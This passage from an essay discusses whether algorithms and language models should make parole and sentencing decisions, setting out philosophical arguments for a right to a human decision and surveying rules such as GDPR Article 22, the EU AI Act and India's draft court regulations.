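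That expectation depends on a drawing, so it is a weak basis for explaining public resistance. A more reliable result is that people in all six experiments expected the computer to act on uncertain evidence more readily than a human would. In the fifth, the gap was larger for punishing the company (0.88 points) than for rewarding it (0.50). English and colleagues suggest that people may think computers can't feel doubt. They did not measure whether this belief made anyone object to a computer judge, but a defendant who held it would have an obvious reason to object.

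### A judge that reads the whole file

A points table has no entry for a letter from a prisoner's future employer, but a language model can read the letter along with the rest of his file and mention it when giving reasons.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman had suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving. The judges had to choose between Kansas law, which would limit part of her damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would allow the full $750,000. The file contained the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of the legal sources they cited. Its eight versions differed in where the accident happened, which state's court was hearing the case, and whether the woman or the driver was more sympathetic.

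GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party. Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate, because the law gave them some discretion in half the versions.

Much of the complaint about individual treatment doesn't apply to a system used in this way. Jorgensen sets aside algorithms that decide a case on all of its evidence, because they raise very different problems from forecasts. GPT-5 learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing, but its answer depended on the facts in this file. The eight versions also test how sensitive the answer is, though only to what is in the file. The answer changed when a legally relevant fact changed, and stayed the same when only the parties' characters changed. A defence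 lawyer could run such a test on her own client's file by altering one fact at a time, which she couldn't do with a human judge, who would remember the previous version.

However, a defendant may want legally irrelevant facts to count. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the older GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case. In some versions the defendant deeply regretted the violence and had gone on to work for reconciliation, and in others he had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The 31 federal judges in the original experiment were more likely to rule for the remorseful defendant, although his remorse had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o followed precedent instead, as law students had. Posner and Saran leave open which way of judging is better, since a judge who departs from the law may be trying to do justice. If being treated as an individual includes a chance of mercy that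 the rules don't provide for, reading a case carefully is not enough to treat the defendant as an individual.

Reasons specific to a case are also of little use if they change each time the question is asked. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o and other models of its generation often gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question, in some cases for up to half of the questions. GPT-5's perfect record suggests that newer models are more consistent, but a court could easily check by running each file several times.

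Even a language model that reads a man's file well still generalises from whatever its training text contained about crime when it estimates his chance of reoffending. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested such estimates on one set of sentencing data and found that they added no predictive value to the recorded facts, which themselves predicted little. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that bias can enter when police or probation staff use language models to fill in risk assessment forms, and that a model's summaries may differ in emphasis depending on the subject's gender. A generalisation about a group could then appear on the form as an observation about one man, who would find it harder to spot and challenge there than in a published table of points.

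## Whether people are owed a human decision

Suppose a state has fixed the faults that critics usually find in parole algorithms. Its system uses each prisoner's whole file and makes fewer mistakes than the parole board it replaced. The state pays compensation for the errors it can identify, and everyone knows who is liable. A man who has served seven years of a ten-year sentence for armed robbery applies for release. The system estimates his risk of violence over the next three years at 40 per cent, and the legislature has set the limit at 20, so it refuses him. A careful board with the same file would also have refused him. An official who hasn't read the file and can't change the result reads him the refusal.

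If the man still has a complaint, it must be that a person should have made the decision, or at least played a larger part in it, because the complaint can't be about the outcome.

### Judges who could be judged

People often defend human judges on the grounds that they notice mistakes a machine would miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this defence to weaken as machines improve. They look for a more lasting one in democratic equality:

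1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement, so that judge and judged could in principle swap places.
2. An algorithm can't take the place of the person it judges.
3. Therefore, an algorithm should not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury. A juror deciding whether a neighbour is guilty of theft knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and that he could be on the jury. They count this among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim it is why juries began. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it has robot defendants.

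The argument explains why people might object to even an accurate algorithm. If only members of a country's royal family could be judges, and the law made them immune from prosecution, their verdicts might be excellent, but citizens would still be judged by people who never have to face the same rules. An algorithm is like these judges because the law cannot punish it.

However, many human judges can't swap places with the people they judge either. A juvenile court judge is too old to be tried there, and an official who decides asylum claims is usually a citizen who will never need asylum. If the argument requires a realistic chance of swapping places, it rules out these officials as well as algorithms. If it requires only that the judge *could have been* in the other person's position, nearly every human qualifies, but it is less clear why so remote a possibility should matter to the person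 being judged.

The people who adopt a formula can also meet the requirement of role reversal. When legislators set the parole limit at 20 per cent, they set it for themselves and their children too. If role reversal is meant to help citizens govern themselves, a public rule that applies to everyone may serve that purpose better than an official's discretion.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that legislators vote on a rule for strangers, whereas a juror has to look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God". This difference is real, but it concerns how much attention the juror pays to the defendant, and someone who could never swap places with him might still pay attention. The robber's complaint on this ground is therefore fairly weak. The official who reads out the refusal could conceivably end up in prison, but she didn't make the decision. The members of an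 ordinary parole board are nearly as unlikely to trade places with the robber as the algorithm is. The argument is much stronger for trials, where a jury of ordinary citizens decides whether a fellow citizen is guilty.

### Whose condemnation it is

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's resentment and disapproval. When a court punishes an attacker, it tells the victim that the community takes the wrong seriously, and when it lets him off, it can seem to accept what he did. If a sentence carries a message of this kind, it matters who is sending it:

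1. A criminal sentence should express the community's condemnation of the crime.
2. Only someone with standing to speak for the community can condemn on its behalf, and only through a decision that is really their own.
3. When a judge passes on whatever sentence an algorithm produces, the decision isn't her own, and the algorithm has no standing.
4. Therefore, a sentence of this kind does not express the community's condemnation.

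Standing means being in a position to blame someone. A thief who scolds another thief may be right that stealing is wrong, but the other thief can fairly question his standing to criticize. A software company may disapprove of robbery, but no one has appointed it to express that disapproval on the public's behalf.

Defenders of this argument imagine two judges who hand out identical sentences. One thinks through every case, while the other always follows a program that is exactly as good as her colleague. If the second judge gives one robber four years and another six, she isn't expressing a view that the second robbery was worse. We can hold her responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but she isn't the author of either sentence.

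The argument allows some sentencing algorithms, because the condemnation a sentence expresses need not come from the judge. If a public agency writes a formula and decides that using a weapon deserves two more years, the agency condemns armed robbery in the public's name. The argument's defenders call their requirement "meaningful public control". Private companies can do the programming if public bodies specify closely enough what the formula should treat as serious. A secret commercial product would fail this requirement, and a system that learned its weights from old cases might also fail unless someone can explain what it learned.

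Critics deny that condemnation depends on the judge's own reasoning. In some countries the law sets a fixed fine for minor shoplifting. A judge who tells a shoplifter that he did wrong and must pay 100 euros still condemns him, even though she didn't choose the amount. Judges also impose mandatory sentences that they think are too harsh. In another of the critics' examples, a president apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated, and the apology seems genuine even though an algorithm works out the compensation.

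A legislature chose both the fixed fine and the mandatory sentence, so they are counterexamples only to the stricter view that the judge must choose, not to the view that the public must have meaningful control. The apology is a better counterexample, but compensation measures what the victims lost, while a sentence is supposed to measure how wrong the crime was. The critics' best point is that a conviction already condemns the offender, whoever works out the sentence. That reduces what is at stake, though most people would think a two-year sentence for rape sends a different message than a ten-year one.

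Human judges can lack standing too. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state may have no right to condemn crimes in which it is complicit. If a government has kept a neighbourhood poor and badly policed, replacing its algorithm with a judge would not give the government standing to blame the people who live there.

By this argument, the robber has little to complain about. A court condemned his crime seven years ago. The refusal to release him is based on a forecast that he is still dangerous, and making a forecast doesn't require the standing to condemn him. He would have a complaint if the state had kept him in prison to express further disapproval, for example because he showed no remorse, and had let a private company's software make that judgement.

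### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a right to a human decision in at least some cases where a great deal is at stake for one person, such as a life sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment. She is mainly interested in decision-makers who already have duties to that person, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant. Her argument doesn't rely on machines making mistakes. She thinks something is lost even if human experts would agree with the machine every time:

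1. These decision-makers owe the person recognition respect, which means taking him seriously as a moral equal simply because he is a person.
2. To show this respect, a moral agent must understand what the decision will mean for his life, endorse it, and take responsibility for it.
3. An AI system can't do this, and someone who merely reports its output doesn't.
4. Therefore, leaving the decision to an AI system denies him the respect he deserves.

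The philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the idea of recognition respect. Susienka adds that a responsible person should feel the seriousness of such a decision, and that we would have reason to worry about a judge who felt nothing when sending someone to prison for life.

Her argument fits the parole case closely. The official hasn't considered what three more years in a cell will do to this man. If he asked the official whether she thinks he is dangerous, she could honestly say only that she doesn't know. Nobody else could tell him either, because nobody has formed an opinion. He might find no fault with the refusal and still feel that the state had decided his future without anyone paying attention to him.

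Susienka also worries about the people who hand over their decisions. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy suffers when citizens stop feeling responsible for their society. Someone who has to apply a law to real people has to keep asking whether it is a good law. A parole board that refused 50 men like the robber each year might come to think that the 20 per cent limit was too strict and tell the legislature so, while the algorithm would go on applying it. Susienka offers no evidence that officials do push for better laws, but it is a plausible benefit that measures of accuracy would not capture.

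Her argument is weaker where she says that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability, and that a person deserves a judgement about his own case instead of a report on people like him. Human experts also generalise from earlier cases.

The most serious objection is that human decisions can be degrading too. Huq (2020), a law professor, writes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in courts and welfare offices with huge caseloads, a powerful stranger often discusses a person's failings in public, ranks him within minutes, and may take a dislike to him. Huq suggests that many people would keep more of their dignity before an impersonal machine.

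Susienka can answer that the rude or hurried judge is failing in her duty and we can criticise her for it. But to say this is to concede that the man deserves careful attention. A human decision doesn't guarantee that attention, since a board that spends four minutes on each prisoner has hardly recognised him as an equal.

Giving every prisoner a human decision could also keep more of them in prison. Suppose 1,000 people apply for parole each year, and a human board would needlessly keep 30 more of them in prison than the algorithm does. Those 30 would lose their freedom so that all 1,000 could get a decision from someone who took responsibility for it. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best choice overall, and she would not stop people from having an AI judge if they want one, for example because they expect human judges to be biased. This suggests letting prisoners choose.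 If the respect shown by a human decision is for the prisoner's benefit, he should be able to give it up. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants preferred the algorithm when they could choose whether a person or an algorithm divided their money.

A prison service could also try to keep both the accuracy and the respect. The official could read the file before meeting the man, then tell him that she has considered his case and agrees with the refusal. Susienka doubts that adding a person is enough, because people under pressure tend to go along with the machine. That is a serious problem if the official's job is to catch errors, but less so if it is to understand a correct decision and take responsibility for it. Her agreement would mean nothing unless she could withhold it, so she would need at least the power to send the case to a full board. She might then introduce new mistakes, though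 far fewer than if she decided every case herself.

### Consideration, explanation and justification

Many people think it is wrong to refuse someone a loan or parole by means of a system that nobody understands, but they disagree about why. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, explain it by what they call duties of consideration. Some of these duties concern evidence. For example, a decision-maker may do wrong by ignoring evidence that is available, or by using evidence that is morally off limits. Others are practical, and concern how she gets from the evidence to a decision. In outline, the argument is:

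1. Someone who makes an important decision about a person has a duty to give that person's case proper consideration.
2. People who rely on an opaque system sometimes fail in this duty.
3. That failure is a weighty reason against using such a system.

This conclusion is more modest than Susienka's. It applies only to opaque systems, and the reason it gives, though weighty, can be outweighed. Unlike Susienka's, it focuses on whether each applicant gets proper consideration. A short points table that officials had designed with care might provide that, even though nobody felt the seriousness of any particular refusal.

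One reply is that people are opaque too. Huq points out that a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court just as baffling as an algorithm. Grant and colleagues treat this as one of the main problems they have to solve. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason for such a double standard in parole is scale. A board member who secretly distrusts men with tattoos affects only the prisoners who come before her, but an algorithm with the same bias could affect every prisoner in the country.

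More transparency may not be what the robber needs, even if we want it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which should give the reasons that moved someone to make a decision, from a justification, which should give the reasons that make it a good one. Popular tools for explaining complex systems don't really reveal what produced their decisions. Suppose a bank's system refuses Steve a loan. The tool builds a much simpler model that also refuses Steve, and uses it to tell him, say, that he would have succeeded with a higher income. But the simple model imitates the real one only for people very like Steve, and another applicant would get a different explanation.

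Babic and colleagues think we can do without such explanations if a system is reliable and its decisions are justified. Doctors, for example, prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. Transparency isn't enough either. A simple, public formula for allocating donated organs could reduce a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who read the formula would see that it shouldn't be trusted.

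Applied to parole, this means telling the man what makes him dangerous. "You have attacked two other prisoners this year" is a proper reason, and he can dispute it. Saying that the system is usually right isn't enough, just as it wouldn't be enough to say that a psychiatrist is. A second program could write such justifications even if the program that made the forecast were impossible to understand. The man and his lawyer could then check the reasons, and they would have good grounds for a challenge if the best one was his choice of car.

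A fluent program can justify almost any decision. Suppose the first system really refused the man because of spelling mistakes in his letters, and the second then found the attacks in his file. The refusal would be correct, and he would know why it was correct. But the first system would have refused him even if he had behaved perfectly that year, and the second would have looked for another reason. A justification can therefore show that a decision was right without showing that any person or system considered his case.

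Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without looking for her true motives. The comparison is helpful, but an appeal court can also overturn the decision. If the justifying program could block any refusal for which it found no good reason, the attacks would matter after all, because without them the man would go free. A prison service that relies on justifications written afterwards should give the program that power, and should use invented files to test whether good behaviour changes the outcome.

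Some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to reasons. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that it is difficult, and may be impossible, to extract what people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. If the man was correctly refused, looking only at outcomes would mean telling him nothing. But he may want to apply again next year, and he can't improve his chances without knowing what counted against him. If the system has reasons that the official can't give him, he has a legitimate complaint, and the state could address it without changing who decides.

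### Huq's alternative

Huq challenges the general idea of a right to a human decision, rather than any one of these arguments. He points out that people choose an algorithm's training data, decide what it should predict, and adjust it until they are satisfied. Every algorithmic decision therefore has some human involvement, and a right to that much would be worthless. To mean anything, the right must require a person to act after the machine has classified the particular applicant. Huq finds no reason that holds in general for this timing to matter so much.

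Accuracy is usually a reason to let a machine decide. Huq discusses only decisions that an agency makes in large numbers and has good records of, such as those on bail and welfare claims, which leaves out most trials. He thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes than people in the decisions he covers. He cites an analysis of domestic violence cases in which relying on a machine's forecasts could have cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. He also gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective program for working out which water pipes were defective. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, and it then found far fewer defective pipes.

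Huq also does not think people have a right to take part in person. Defendants usually take part through lawyers, and the American constitution protects their choice of lawyer more clearly than any personal role. Some people may want a human judge because they hope for mercy, but nobody can claim mercy as a right, since officials are free to withhold it.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor had information the system lacked, and a right to human review would have helped her. Huq accepts this, but replies that every extra step in a procedure has drawbacks, and that routine human review could do more harm to applicants as a group than good to people like Taylor. That depends on how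 often reviewers improve decisions, which varies by agency. Her case also calls for a narrower right than a human decision, since what she needed was for someone to check a fact.

Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 40 in every 100 prisoners given a 40 per cent risk of violence should go on to be violent. Calibration alone would not protect anyone. If 15 per cent of all prisoners would be violent, a system that gave every one of them a 15 per cent risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Huq also wants the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination, so a court would have to look at more than calibration.

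Under Huq's proposal, a successful lawsuit could improve the system for everybody, whereas a reviewer corrects one decision at a time. But a prisoner can't tell from his own case whether the system is well calibrated. He would need the results of thousands of other cases and an expert to analyse them, so the right would be of little use unless the state published those results or a charity sued on prisoners' behalf.

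Huq would say that the robber has no complaint left, because the system is accurate and its use is fair, which is all that Huq's right would give him. He writes that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may find it perfectly normal to do without. This is too dismissive, because the man has practical reasons for wanting to know what counted against him and to put his side to someone who can act on it. Huq is more convincing about the drawbacks of requiring human decisions. The case of a *correct* refusal doesn't show that other prisoners should spend more time in jail so that a person can make every decision. It does support a less burdensome remedy, in which someone reads the file, gives the man reasons, and can reopen the case if his answer is good.

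### What the law grants

Some laws and official guidelines offer a stronger right to a human decision than others. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sorts the proposals into three types. Some let people challenge an AI decision before a human reviewer, some let them opt out and have a human decide instead, and some keep machines out of certain decisions. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed the right in some form. But many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which rarely give anyone a claim in court.

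The best-known binding rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan. The bank could comply by letting the customer phone an employee who reconsiders the decision. In practice, Article 22 therefore often gives people a human review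 of an automated decision rather than a decision made by a human from the start.

The word "solely" also limits the article. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that many automated systems only supplement human judgement and so appear to fall outside the article. Regulators have tried to prevent the most obvious evasion, which is to add an official who just reads out the result. Huq cites official guidance under which human involvement counts only if the person reviews the case and takes other factors into account.

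In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the lender could have avoided Article 22 because a person had signed the letter, and SCHUFA could have avoided it by saying it had decided nothing. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

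In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month. It held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced the result. A justification written afterwards, of the kind Babic and colleagues defend, would not meet this requirement.

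The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a British law of 2025 permits most solely automated decisions by default, including most forecasts of reoffending, if certain safeguards are in place. Critics say the law encourages organisations to add a person for show.

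The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. This right will have little practical force before December 2027 because the Act's rules on such systems have been delayed.

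Courts have sometimes set firmer limits. In the *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. India may go much further. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, quotes draft regulations that its Supreme Court published for consultation in June 2026. The draft would forbid AI systems to decide cases or pass sentence, and ban risk scores for bail and reoffending, even as advice. Courts could still use AI for work such as translation and legal research.

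| Rule | What it gives the person |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision, with exceptions; under the contract and consent exceptions, a human review and a chance to contest |
| Britain's 2025 law | Information, a chance to comment, a human review and a chance to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation |
| *Loomis* | A human decision that may take the score into account |
| India's draft | A human decision without any risk score |

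India's draft would prevent courts from depending on a bad algorithm, but it would also rule out a good one. If a judge needed a simple formula to see that a defendant was safe to release, the defendant would stay in jail. Meehl and Dawes warned about this kind of harm, and India has particular reason to consider it because its courts have more than 56 million cases waiting.

The robber could not use Article 22 even if he were in an EU prison, because the GDPR doesn't apply to authorities carrying out criminal penalties. A separate 2016 EU directive covers them. It bans solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. So a state would need a law allowing it to use the parole system, and the man could then ask for a person to intervene. The directive's preamble mentions a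 chance to give his side and get an explanation, but the article guarantees only the intervention and doesn't define how much that person has to do.
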